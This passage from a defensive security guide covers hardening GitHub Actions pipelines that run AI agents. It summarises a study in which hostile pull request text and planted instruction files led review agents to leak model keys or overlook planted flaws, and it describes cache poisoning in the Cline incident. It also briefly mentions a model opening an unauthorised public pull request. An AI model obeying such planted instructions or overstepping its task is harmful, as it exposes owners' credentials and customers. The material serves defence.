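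GitHub's account describes the design but gives no results from attacks on it, so it doesn't show how well the containers resist them. The containers share one virtual machine, so a flaw in the container system could expose what the proxy and the gateway hold. GitHub records traffic at the firewall, requests at the proxy and tool calls at the gateway, so a team can at least reconstruct what an agent did.

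For shop/web, the two small jobs are enough if the agent only adds labels and can call its model with the repository token. If the team wants an agent that writes replies, proposes fixes or needs a separate model key, Agentic Workflows provides the proxy and the checks so the team doesn't have to build them. A user must approve the run before a pull request opened by the built-in GitHub Actions bot can start the repository's test workflows (also in RSS Parrot's copy of the June announcements).

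### Which of GitHub's planned controls have arrived

In March 2026, GitHub (2026) published a roadmap for Actions that would make some of these precautions part of the platform. By November, some items had arrived and others remained uncertain:

| Control | Target set in March 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and which events may start workflows | Preview between late June and late September | Public preview since June |
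| Lock file that fixes the exact version of every action | Preview between late June and late September | Public preview by October |
| Secrets tied to a branch, environment or workflow | Preview between late June and late September | Unconfirmed |
| Separate permission for managing secrets | General release between late June and late September | Unconfirmed |
| Network firewall for GitHub's own runners | Preview between late September and late December | Unconfirmed |

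On 18 June, GitHub (2026) announced the rules on starting workflows. A team can use them to let a contributor push code but not run workflows, which is also useful for a coding agent's account. Griffiths (2026), a developer advocate at GitHub, listed the lock files in her newsletter of 19 October.

The unconfirmed items would help most with agents. GitHub would check a workflow's path or branch against a scoped secret's conditions before releasing the secret, so a modified or unexpected workflow would not get it, as it could with a repository-level secret. Until the team finds this option in its settings, it should keep any remaining secrets in a deployment environment that only the main branch can use.

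The planned network firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so it would keep working even if an attacker gained full control of that machine. The firewall in Agentic Workflows runs inside the machine and covers only the agent's container. An organisation could first record the destinations its jobs connect to, then block all others. For now, a team that does not use Agentic Workflows should assume that an agent on GitHub's machines can send data anywhere.

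### Agents that review pull requests

Suppose the shop adds an agent that reviews pull requests, including those from forks, which are strangers' own copies of the repository. This agent usually works in a copy of the proposed change, where a stranger may have written any of the files. The issue-sorting agent does not have this problem, because an issue starts a workflow from main, so all the files in its working directory have passed review.

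*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in real GitHub Actions runs. For each run, the researchers' program creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow and submits an issue or pull request that contains the attack. It then checks through GitHub's interface whether the attack worked, and deletes the repository. For attacks meant to make the reviewer overlook a planted flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers read every reported verdict.

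They tried eleven attacks on five workflows that used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and repeated each attack five times. Every vendor's agent failed against at least one serious attack. Workflows like these are common. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's.

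The researchers ran 69 combinations of attack, task and model in a real pipeline and compared the results with the predictions of three simulated benchmarks. Fourteen of the combinations worked. The best simulation, AgentDojo, missed ten of these, and the other two missed all of them. One cause was GitHub's standard checkout action, which copies the repository's code to the runner. By default, it also saves the repository token in that copy's configuration file, where the agent can read it. The simulations didn't include this file, so an agent that looked for the token found nothing.

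### Why instruction files were the worst channel

Like Copilot, other AI reviewers can take their instructions from the branch under review. Projects explain their conventions in files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. The agent's software loads these files before the task begins and presents them to the model as instructions from the project's owner. If a stranger adds such a file to a pull request, the agent will treat it as the owner's instructions before anyone has accepted the change.

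Text in a pull request's description has less authority, and most models in the study resisted it. In one comparison, Isbarov and colleagues told Google's agent to reveal its model key. The instruction failed in every run with all three Gemini models when it was in the description, and the same instruction succeeded in every run when it was in GEMINI.md. The Gemini software had removed the key from the commands it started but kept it in its main process, much as Claude Code had.

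An instruction file can also do damage without exposing a credential. In another test, the pull request contained a subtle security flaw and an instruction file that narrowed the scope of the review. Claude kept to the narrower scope and did not report the flaw, but it did when the file was absent. Restricting the agent's tools cannot prevent this, because the attack succeeds when the agent leaves something out of its review.

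GitHub's usual advice for pull requests from forks is to run workflows on the `pull_request` event, which gives the job a read-only token and no stored secrets. This protects credentials but doesn't stop a pull request from misleading the reviewer. It also leaves an agent without its stored model key, so a team that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' pull requests may be tempted to use `pull_request_target`, which supplies secrets and a stronger token. Google's example uses `pull_request`, and the researchers changed it to `pull_request_target` for their tests.

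GitHub has since made that arrangement harder to create by accident. GitHub (2026) changed the checkout action in June so that it refuses to fetch a fork's code in a `pull_request_target` run unless the workflow explicitly permits it. The change does not cover other events, such as comments on issues, or code that a workflow fetches with a different tool. GitHub also plans to block `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories and has moved the start of enforcement to 2 December 2026.

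The instruction-file problem extends beyond GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the attacks with Claude Code on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and both succeeded in all five runs on each platform. That is a small sample with one agent, but the attack requires only a checkout that puts the stranger's file where the agent looks for instructions.

### What each defence stopped

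The researchers then tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to measure how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Do not save the repository token at checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
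| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| The first three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three and the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Adding one line to the workflow file, `persist-credentials: false` under the checkout step, prevents the token from being saved and had no downside in these tests. Any job that does not need to push code should have this line, whether or not the job runs an agent. shop/web's `propose` job needs it too, although its token is read-only.

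Combining the first three defences still left two attacks possible. One used the pull request's description to persuade the reviewer to approve a flawed change. The other made the agent process and write as much text as possible to run up the owner's bill. With Claude Opus 4.7, this cost the owner $1.11 per pull request, so an attacker who paid nothing to open a hundred pull requests would cost the owner about $111.

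The author filter alone and the full combination both stopped all nine attacks, and the filter alone completed one more task. The filter was bound to stop these attacks because they all came from outside authors, whom it turns away. It would not stop an attack that used an already merged instruction file or a trusted colleague's stolen account, whereas the other three defences would still limit the damage. With only five ordinary tasks, a difference of one is weak evidence of how much work a real team would lose.

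Preventing the agent from merging changes stopped none of the attacks as the researchers defined them, because the agent still wrote a misleading review or revealed a credential. The restriction was still useful because it kept the agent from acting on its own bad review, but a person who trusts that review may still merge the change.

Removing Markdown files only partly solves the instruction-file problem. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from files in another format, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test whether these could be used in an attack, but they warn that any fixed list of files will become outdated as vendors add features. For shop/web, it would be more robust to start the reviewing agent in a copy of main and give it the proposed changes as a text comparison. The agent would then load only instructions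 that had passed review. It would still see a stranger's instruction file in the comparison, but the file would have no more authority than the rest of the change.

Asking a maintainer to approve each run triggered by an outsider works only if the maintainer reads the change first. Refusing a run stops any attack because the agent never starts, but if the maintainer approves it without noticing a hostile file, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step.

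### Whether better models would be enough

Some developers expect this problem to disappear as models learn to recognise hostile instructions, and the study partly supports this. Excluding the attack on the owner's bill, six of the nine models refused every instruction in an issue or pull request description. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted both instruction-file attacks, while older models from the same companies followed the instructions. OpenAI reports further progress with GPT-6 Astra, which the study did not test.

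The other seven models followed both instruction files every time. They include Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model in the study, so newer models were not always safer. The decision is also harder for a model here than with ordinary prompt injection, because its software presents the file as the owner's instructions, and a model that routinely ignored such files would be useless to the projects that depend on them.

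The two good results also rest on few runs. Each attack failed five times out of five, but a model that gives in occasionally can easily produce five refusals in a row. Isbarov and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit a small sample. When there are no successes in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

```
upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)
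```

With five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%, so an attack that failed in all five runs could still work more than 40% of the time. Pooling the two attacks on a model into ten runs would lower the limit only to about 28%, and would require assuming that both attacks have the same chance of working.

To bring the limit below 5%, a team would need 73 runs without a successful attack. Even a 5% success rate may be too high when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and works 5% of the time, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A more resistant model is still worth choosing because it stops many attempts and makes the remaining ones easier to notice, but it cannot replace restrictions on what the job holds, which work the same way on every attempt.

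### The Agents Rule of Two

Microsoft recommends a rule of thumb called the Agents Rule of Two. An AI-powered workflow should never combine all three of these capabilities:

- processing untrusted input, such as issues and pull requests
- access to sensitive systems or secrets
- changing anything, or communicating with the outside.

The rule is easy to apply to a list of jobs, and the exercise shows which part of the design each job relies on:

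| Job in shop/web | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes or outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original issue-sorting job | Yes | Yes, the model key | Yes |
| `propose` | Yes | No | Yes, because its network is open |
| `apply` | Only a checked proposal | Yes, a token that can edit issues | Yes |

The original job breaks the rule. The `propose` job satisfies it because it can't access anything sensitive. Whether `apply` satisfies it depends on the check. Accepting only approved labels is harmless no matter who influenced the choice, but if the script accepted free text, a stranger's input would in effect reach a job with the other two capabilities. The rule covers AI-powered workflows and `apply` contains no model, but the 419 Prompt-to-Script cases suggest that the same reasoning holds.

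Two capabilities can be enough to cause harm. GitHub points out that an agent with no secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues or post objectionable links. An agent that reviews pull requests and can only write comments also satisfies the rule, but an instruction file can make it overlook a flaw. The rule also counts adding a label the same as publishing a package, so the team still has to decide how much each permission matters.

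A team can also apply the rule to each workflow separately and miss the connections between workflows. The files, caches and outputs that leave an agent's job are untrusted input for whatever reads them next, as the cache was in the Cline incident.

The rule lets an agent hold secrets and make changes if it reads nothing from outsiders, so it would allow a release-notes agent to run in the deploy job if the agent read only the team's own commits. But agents can overstep without an attacker, as OpenAI's model did with its public pull request, so the team should keep agents out of the deploy job even when everything they read is trustworthy.

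## Keeping agent-written code from running with deployment rights

The shop keeps its agents out of the deploy job, but code written by the coding agent can still run there because the pipeline executes parts of every merged change. The team therefore needs to run the repository's code in one job and deploy from another.

### How an edit becomes a command

A pipeline runs more of a repository than its workflow file shows. GitHub warns that build scripts, test commands, dependencies and configuration files can all run their author's code, even without an obvious build step. For example, some test tools load a configuration file that is itself a program.

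| What the agent edits | When it executes | Where this happens in shop/web |
|---|---|---|
| A test or the test tool's configuration | When a job runs the tests | Test job |
| The list of libraries | During installation, and when a program loads the library | Test job and build job |
| The Dockerfile or a build script | When a job builds the image | Build job |
| The deploy script | During deployment | Deploy job, with the deploy role |
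| An infrastructure definition, which describes the cloud resources the shop needs | When a tool plans or applies the change | Any job that manages the cloud account |

Code owners have to approve changes to the deploy script, but only for the paths they own. If the script loads a helper from a tools directory that nobody owns, the agent can change what the deploy job does by editing the helper, without a code owner's approval.

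The package manager npm is closing one of these routes. GitHub, which owns npm, says version 12 turns off installation scripts by default and lets a team approve the ones it needs. A library's code can still run when a test or build loads it.

### Splitting the pipeline in three stages

In the first stage, the team moves every command that runs the repository's code into jobs without deployment rights. These jobs install libraries, run the tests and build the image. They get no stored secrets, no ID-token permission and a repository token that can only read. The workflow file should set these limits explicitly. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) explains that GitHub made the read-only token the default in February 2023 only for new organisations and repositories, so an older repository may still give each job a token that can write. GitHub's automatic limits on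 pull requests from forks do not apply, because the coding agent pushes its branches directly to shop/web.

In the second stage, the team removes the repository's code from the deploy job. The job no longer checks out shop/web or calls its deploy script. Its few commands are in shop/release, along with the names of the cloud account, the service and the image registry. The agent has no write access to shop/release.

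In the third stage, the team identifies the image by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. If anybody changes one byte of the image, the digest changes too. The relevant lines of the workflow in shop/web now look like this:

```
jobs:
  build:
    permissions:
      contents: read
    outputs:
      digest: ${{ steps.image.outputs.digest }}

  deploy:
    needs: build
    permissions:
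      id-token: write
    uses: shop/release/.github/workflows/deploy.yml@main
    with:
      digest: ${{ needs.build.outputs.digest }}
```

The build job saves the image as a file, and the workflow in shop/release then does the following:

1. It checks that the digest consists of `sha256:` and 64 hexadecimal digits. This value comes from a job that ran the agent's code, so the deploy job must treat it as untrusted text.
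2. It downloads the image file from the same run, calculates the digest again and stops if the two differ.
3. It logs in to the cloud, copies the image to the shop's registry and tells the service to run the image with that digest.

None of these steps starts the program inside the image, so the agent's code does not run on a machine that has the deploy role.

Many teams deploy by a tag such as `web:latest` rather than by a digest, which always refers to the same contents. Anyone with write access to the registry can move a tag to another image, so the service might start a different image from the one the build job produced.

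Transferring a large image as a file can be slow, so a team may prefer to let the build job push the image directly to the registry, using a role that can only add images. A hostile build could then fill the registry with unwanted images, but they would not reach customers as long as the deploy job accepts only the digest from its own run.

Keeping the tests in a separate job from the build also helps. If both run on one machine, a test can alter the image before the job calculates its digest. The deploy job can wait for both jobs to succeed and take its image only from the build job.

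The split protects the deploy role, but it does not make the image safe. A hostile build script can produce a hostile image with a valid digest, and that image will run in production with whatever access the shop's program has to customer data. People still have to review the source code, and checks on an image's origin are part of approving a release.

### When deployment has to run repository code

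Some deployments have to run code from the repository. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud resources, compares infrastructure definitions with what exists and makes the changes needed to match them, which requires cloud access. The definitions determine which plugins Terraform loads and can make it run other programs, in some cases while it is only planning a change. A job that plans a change from the agent's branch may therefore run code the agent chose before anyone has read the definitions.

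A read-only role limits the damage but can still expose secrets. Terraform keeps a record of the resources it manages, and this record often contains passwords.

The safest arrangement for shop/web is to move the definitions to a separate repository, shop/infra, with its own cloud role. The agent can propose changes there, but the jobs on its branches only check the format and have no cloud access. A release reviewer reads the definitions before any job plans the change with real credentials. The plan then needs its own approval before a job applies it.

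The team should also restrict plugins and shared modules to approved sources and pin them to exact versions. The role that applies the plan should have access only to the resources in the definitions. Like the deploy role, it should not be able to edit trust policies or extend its own permissions.

If infrastructure definitions must be reviewed before they run, a developer has to wait for a reviewer before seeing the effect of even a small change. The team can avoid much of this delay by letting unreviewed definitions run in a test account with no customer data.

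Database migrations, which change the structure of the shop's tables, raise the same problem. The deploy job can start the migration in a container in the cloud instead of running it on its own machine. That container gets a database login that can alter the shop's tables and nothing else, so the migration's code never has the deploy role. A faulty migration could still destroy data, so every migration needs careful review and a recent backup.

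### Five channels that can rejoin the jobs

Even when the jobs are separate, a trigger, a saved file or a shared machine can bring untrusted code back into a privileged job.

| Channel | Warning sign | GitHub's current default |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request_target` | The workflow fetches the pull request's code and then runs a build, test or script | Blocked in public repositories without their own policy from 2 December 2026, with warnings before that; no block in private ones |
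| A workflow started by another workflow | It downloads files from the first run and executes them or inserts them into commands | Allowed, though the checkout action refuses a fork's code if a pull request started the first run |
| Shared cache | A release workflow restores saved libraries or build files | Read-only on main for events that outsiders can trigger; writable for pushes, schedules and manual runs |
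| Artifact | The deploy job finds its file by name or tag, with no digest | Allowed; the workflow's author has to treat the file as untrusted |
| Self-hosted runner | Tests and deployments use the same machine, and it survives from one job to the next | The team has to isolate and replace its own machines |

### Pull requests with the base repository's rights

GitHub added the `pull_request_target` trigger in 2020 so that projects could label and comment on pull requests from forks. An ordinary `pull_request` run cannot do this because its token is read-only. A `pull_request_target` run has the rights of the repository that receives the pull request, and it starts without manual approval (The Hacker News, 2026).

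The trigger is safe as long as the job uses only code from the default branch. It becomes dangerous when the workflow's author makes the job fetch the proposed code and run its tests, perhaps because the tests need a private library. Fetching the code does no harm by itself, but running any of it gives whoever proposed it access to the job's token and secrets.

Attackers search many projects for this mistake. The Japanese trade-press article *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026) describes a campaign, begun in March 2026, in which six accounts sent more than 500 malicious pull requests. One account sent over 475 of them in 26 hours. Wiz put the success rate below 10%, and most targeted projects had suitable precautions, but a rate just under 10% would still mean almost 50 successful attempts.

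The best fix is to use `pull_request` for anything that builds or tests code. If a workflow also has to post a comment, the team can post it from a separate job that never runs the proposed code. Shop/web doesn't need `pull_request_target`, so its administrator can block the trigger with a policy.

GitHub will block the `pull_request_target` trigger by default from 2 December (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Until then, it lets affected runs continue and shows administrators which ones it would block. It also scheduled two-hour trials of the block for 9 and 16 November. A project that depends on the trigger can allow it for named workflow files. The default does not replace a team's existing event policy, so teams with older policies need to check them.

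Another of GitHub's protections does not cover the coding agent. The checkout action blocks fetching a fork's code in `pull_request_target` runs, but GitHub says pull requests from the same repository are unaffected. The action would not stop such a workflow in shop/web from running code from the agent's branch.

An environment restricted to main does not stop such a job either. Since December 2025, GitHub has taken the workflow for this trigger from the default branch, as GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) explains, which keeps outdated, vulnerable copies on other branches from running. But GitHub also checks the environment's branch rule against the default branch, so a job that names the production environment passes even though a stranger's pull request started it. The ID token's `ref` claim presumably also contains main. The shop's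 requirement for the reusable workflow in shop/release would still reject a job written elsewhere, and on Google Cloud the condition on `event_name` would also reject the run.

For ordinary `pull_request` runs, GitHub checks the pull request's merge reference against the environment's rule, so a rule that permits only `main` keeps these runs out of the environment. If existing workflows stop working, GitHub suggests adding that reference to the permitted branches, but the team should never do this for production.

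Previews need particular care in a web shop, because developers like to see a working copy of each proposed change. Cloud Posse, an infrastructure company, hardened the preview workflow for its documentation site. The company's *Security Update* advises against using `pull_request_target` to publish a pull request's content in a trusted location. The shop can put previews in a separate cloud account, on a different domain, with invented customer data.

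Other code hosts handle outside contributions differently. Forgejo's *Security of Pull Requests* says workflows from a public repository's forks need approval before they run. On GitLab, a project member can run a fork's pipeline in the parent project. This may expose the parent's variables and runners, so the member has to read the change first.

### Workflows started by other workflows

GitHub's `workflow_run` trigger starts one workflow when another finishes. Teams often use it to report test results. The first workflow tests a stranger's code without secrets, and the second uses a stronger token to post the results as a comment. The second workflow comes from the default branch, but the results it reads may come from the stranger's code.

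The second workflow should therefore accept only a few simple values and check each one. If it reports test coverage, it can require a number between 0 and 100. It should identify the pull request from GitHub's own records, since a hostile test could supply a different pull request's number. The `apply` job takes the same precaution with an agent's proposed labels.

Shop/web can deploy without the trigger, because a push to main starts a single run that includes both its build and deploy jobs. If a team must keep these jobs in separate workflows, the deploy workflow should continue only if the build workflow was started by a push to main in the same repository. Checking the branch name alone is not enough, because a fork can have a branch called main too.

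### Shared caches

Files that an untrusted job puts in a cache can later run in a release job, as happened in the TanStack attack. GitHub therefore tells teams to treat files restored from a cache as untrusted input.

The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a computer vision library for Python, worked similarly. Houwing reports that the attackers opened a pull request whose branch name contained a command, and a workflow inserted the name into a shell script, which ran the command. The attackers used the access this gave them to alter the cache. The project's release workflow then restored the altered files and built two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers uploaded two more releases with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

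GitHub's read-only default now stops runs triggered by outsiders from writing directly to the main branch's cache. Ordinary `pull_request` runs can still write to a cache, but only one scoped to the pull request, which runs on main do not use. GitLab likewise keeps separate caches for protected and unprotected branches by default.

The default leaves a gap because it depends on who can trigger a run, not on what the job reads. GitHub still gives scheduled and manual runs write access. If the shop ran its issue-sorting agent once a night instead of after each new issue, the agent would read the same text from strangers, but its job could again write to the main branch's cache.

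The team can close this gap with `cache-mode`, a setting that limits what a job may do with the cache. *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes it as a response to the technique behind recent compromises. Every job that runs an agent should have read-only access or none. Teams that run GitHub on their own servers should check these jobs' access themselves, because GitHub announced the read-only default only for its hosted services.

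Using no cache for releases is simpler, and GitHub also recommends this in the documentation for its code scanner, CodeQL. The rule has to cover shop/web's build job as well as its deploy job, because an altered library in the build could put hostile code into the image that the deploy job sends to customers, even though it could not obtain the deploy role. Installing every library from scratch may add a few minutes to a release. The test jobs can keep their caches, because nothing they produce goes into the image.

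### Artifacts and self-hosted runners

Artifacts can carry hostile files in much the same way. A deploy job that fetches "the latest build" may receive a file from a pull request. If the job unpacks an archive over its working directory, a file in the archive can replace a script the job runs next. The shop's deploy job avoids both problems because it takes one image from its own run, checks the digest and executes nothing from the image. If a job must unpack an archive, it should do so in an empty directory and read only the expected files.

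Artifacts can also leak credentials. Houwing notes that Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found tokens in build artifacts from projects owned by Google, Microsoft and AWS. This can happen when a job uploads its whole working directory, which may include the saved repository token. The shop's build job should upload only the image file.

Self-hosted runners are machines that the team supplies, often because it needs special hardware or access to an internal network. A test job can leave behind a changed program or a background process that interferes with the next deployment on the same machine. GitHub advises teams to isolate these machines and not reuse them across runs. Cleaning the working directory between jobs is not enough, because a test may have changed files elsewhere.

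The fix is to create a new machine for each job and delete it afterwards, and to keep deployments on a separate group of machines that test jobs cannot use. Shop/web doesn't need its own hardware and can keep using GitHub's fresh virtual machines. On Google Cloud, the trust policy can enforce this by requiring the `runner_environment` claim to be `github-hosted`.

### What happened at Cline

Cline is an AI coding agent with a command-line version that people install from npm. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised release of it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

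In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Its repository token let it edit issues but only read the code, which looked like a sensible limit. The workflow also had none of the credentials Cline used to publish releases.

The issue-sorting job shared a cache with the nightly release workflow. According to Willison (2026), both workflows saved their installed libraries under the same cache key, so the release would accept files that the issue-sorting job had written. An outsider who controlled the agent could replace those files and run code in the release workflow, which held the publishing credentials. Those credentials were for test versions, but Khan points out in *Clinejection* that the registries gave them the same power as the ones for production releases.

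Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had reported the flaw privately on 1 January. Cline did not act on the report until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. npm's management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished.

Eight days later, an unknown person used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline found that this release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an installation script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, to the user's machine. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token just under eight hours after the release. It found no unauthorised changes to its source code and no other unauthorised releases.

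The company has confirmed the vulnerable workflow, the failed token replacement and the unauthorised release, but not how the attacker obtained the token. Rizwan explains what an attacker "could" do with the issue and the cache, but never says that this attacker did it. He credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, which makes the cache a plausible route.

Other accounts are more definite. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after the disclosure. Cline had already removed the workflow by then, so if the attacker did use the flaw, the theft must have happened earlier. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* claims that someone found Khan's test material and used it against Cline. It also says Cline discovered its mistake with the token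 on 11 February and replaced the credentials again, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that the token still worked on 17 February. The AI Incident Database lists an article by Socket whose title calls the cache poisoning "suspected", which is the fairest description of the public evidence.

Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using caches in workflows with publishing credentials, and moved its npm releases to OIDC. It now tests whether a revoked credential still works instead of relying on a management page. GitHub's read-only cache default, introduced four months after the incident, would now block the suspected route.

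### Why actions need a full commit identifier

The deploy job in shop/release still runs code that the shop did not write, because it uses an action to log in to the cloud. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag such as `v4`. The action's owner, or anyone who takes over its repository, can move that tag to different code at any time.

On 18 May 2026, an attacker redirected tags of actions-cool/issues-helper, an action for managing issues. According to Robert's *actions-cool/issues-helper*, the attacker redirected 53 tags in less than 3 minutes and 16 seconds. The attacker also redirected 15 tags of a second action from the same organisation. Any workflow that used one of these tags would run the attacker's code the next time it started, even if its own repository had not changed.

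According to StepSecurity, a company that monitors pipelines, the malicious code searched the memory of the runner process that holds a workflow's decrypted secrets and sent what it found to an outside server. Giving a secret to only one step therefore makes a job no safer, because another step on the same machine may still be able to read it. GitHub has a network firewall in technical preview that records connections to outside servers but does not yet block them.

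Researchers did not establish how the attacker got into the repository. Socket told The Hacker News that the attack was probably connected to a campaign against npm packages, because both sent stolen data to the same domain. Only workflows that referred to a safe version of the action by its full commit identifier were unaffected.

A full commit identifier is a string of 40 hexadecimal digits that Git, the system that stores the code's history, calculates from the commit's contents. It works like an image digest. Nobody can move it to other code, so a workflow that uses it keeps running the version that the team reviewed. In a workflow file, the reference replaces the tag, and a comment can record the version for human readers:

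```
uses: example/cloud-login@<40-digit commit identifier>  # v4.2.1
```

The team has to take the commit identifier from the action's official release, because GitHub can also find a commit under the original repository's name when it exists only in a fork. The attacker used such a commit in May. A pull request that replaces one long identifier with another is almost impossible to judge by eye, so if the coding agent proposes an update, the reviewer should look up the new commit and confirm that it belongs to the action's published history.

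An action can call other actions by tag, and fixing the outer one does not fix those. Lock files, which GitHub (2026) made generally available on 28 October, solve this by recording an exact commit for each action and every action it calls, while the workflow keeps its readable tags. Administrators can require a lock file. Since the file is in the .github directory, shop/web's release reviewers already have to approve changes to it. A team that prefers to write commit identifiers directly into its workflows can use an older policy that makes any workflow with an unfixed action fail, which GitHub (2025) introduced.

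Neither method shows that the chosen code is safe, as GitHub (2026) warned when it released the preview of lock files. A team that locks a malicious commit will run it every time. Workflows with fixed versions also miss automatic improvements. In July, GitHub updated older versions of its checkout action to refuse code from forks. Workflows that used a major-version tag received the change automatically, but those that used a full commit identifier did not.

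Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, can keep these references current. It now waits until a new version is at least three days old, which gives researchers time to notice a malicious one, but it still proposes security fixes immediately. The team can also use as few actions as possible in the deploy job, which reduces the work of updating them and limits the code that runs on a machine that can obtain the deploy role.

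## Approving a release

In shop/web, merging into main still starts a deployment immediately, so the person who approves the pull request is the last to look at a change before it reaches customers. Requiring approval for the production environment adds a second decision after the build, before the deploy job can obtain the cloud role.

### Settings for the production environment

The steps of the deploy job are in shop/release, but the job runs as part of a workflow run in shop/web, so an administrator configures the environment there:

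| Setting | Choice for shop/web | Plan needed in a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted branches | Only the branch `main` | Pro, Team or Enterprise |
| Required reviewers | The release-reviewers team | Enterprise |
| Prevent self-review | On | Enterprise |
| Administrator bypass | Off | Enterprise |

According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, all four work in a public repository on any current plan. A private repository on the Team plan gets the branch restriction but not required reviewers, so a person has to approve the change at the merge or in a service outside GitHub.

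To limit which branches can deploy, the administrator should choose "Selected branches and tags" and enter `main`. With "Protected branches only", every branch can deploy if the repository has no branch protection rules.

GitHub allows up to six people or teams as reviewers, but a single approval lets the job run. A longer list lets more people approve the job without making approval stricter. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so a bot user could qualify. For this reason, the reviewing team should contain only people.

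Before GitHub introduced the self-review setting, a required reviewer could start a run and then approve it, as GitHub's *Actions* (2023) explains. The setting bars the account that started the run from approving it. In shop/web, that is the account that merged the pull request. If the coding agent merges its own pull request after a colleague approves it, the setting bars only the agent, so the developer who gave the agent the task could approve the release herself. GitHub's branch rules can prevent this by letting only named people merge into main.

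By default, an administrator can skip all these rules. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a button that starts every waiting job once the administrator enters a comment. If the team turns this bypass off, an administrator could still change the environment's settings, but that takes a separate and more conspicuous step. Urgent repairs will then also need a second person, so the team needs enough reviewers to cover nights and holidays.

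While the deploy job waits, it cannot read the environment's secrets. It also cannot request an ID token, because it has not started.

### What the reviewer approves

On GitHub, a reviewer approves a release by selecting an environment and clicking "Approve and deploy". The waiting job then runs, and what it does depends on how the team wrote it. If the job deploys an image by its tag, another build could move the tag to a different image after the reviewer has checked the release but before she clicks. The job would then deploy an image she had never reviewed, and GitHub would still record her approval.

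An approval is specific only if it identifies three things: the source commit, the digest of the artifact and the target. The shop's deploy job already takes its digest from its own run, so the image cannot change while the job waits. The reviewer also needs to see these values. A small job in shop/release can print them before the approval:

```
Commit:    <40-digit commit identifier>, on main
Image:     sha256:<64-digit digest>
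Target:    production, service shop-web
Replaces:  <commit and digest now running>
```

This job must calculate the digest from the image file itself and run nothing from shop/web. If the build job wrote the summary, the agent's code could falsify it.

A release may include several merges, so the reviewer should read the whole difference between the commit in production and the one awaiting approval, rather than only the latest pull request. A run can also wait for days while newer versions go out, and approving it then would put old code back into production. The deploy job should therefore stop if its commit is older than the one now running, unless somebody has asked for a rollback.

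### Checking a provenance attestation

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source and workflow produced an artifact. The deploy job can use it to confirm the commit and workflow directly. According to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*, the record includes the workflow, the repository, the commit and the event that started the run.

A job needs the ID-token permission to sign an attestation, but the shop's build job must not have that permission because it runs the agent's code. The team therefore moves the build into a second reusable workflow, build.yml in shop/release, with two jobs. One builds the image without the permission. The other receives the finished image file, calculates its digest and signs the attestation, without running any code from shop/web. The signing job still cannot assume the deploy role, because its ID token does not name the production environment.

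Before logging in to the cloud, the deploy job checks the image with GitHub's command-line tool:

```
gh attestation verify web-image.tar \
  --repo shop/web \
  --signer-workflow shop/release/.github/workflows/build.yml \
  --source-ref refs/heads/main \
  --source-digest <40-digit commit identifier> \
  --deny-self-hosted-runners
```

The tool calculates the file's digest, looks for a matching attestation and checks its signature. The `--repo` option requires an image from shop/web, whereas checking only the owner would also allow one from shop/docs. GitHub's *gh attestation verify* explains that the tool normally expects the signing workflow to be in the same repository, so a team that signs in a reusable workflow has to name it. The two source options require the image to have been built from main, at the commit the reviewer saw. The last option rejects attestations from self-hosted runners.

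A team that wants a stricter check can add `--signer-digest`, which requires the signing workflow to match one exact version, according to ManKier's *gh-attestation-verify*. Someone must then update the value whenever build.yml changes.

The team should also keep the tool up to date. Older versions accepted an image with any attestation, such as a signed list of its components. GitHub's *Recent improvements to Artifact Attestations* (2025) announced that the tool now looks for provenance by default. Signing the image adds no security unless a job runs this check.

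### What a valid attestation does not prove

The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 had valid attestations. SLSA (2026), the project behind an industry framework for grading how well builds resist tampering, explains that the attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch. This information was accurate because TanStack's release workflow had run, but with an attacker's code inside it. The packages would therefore have passed a check like the one above.

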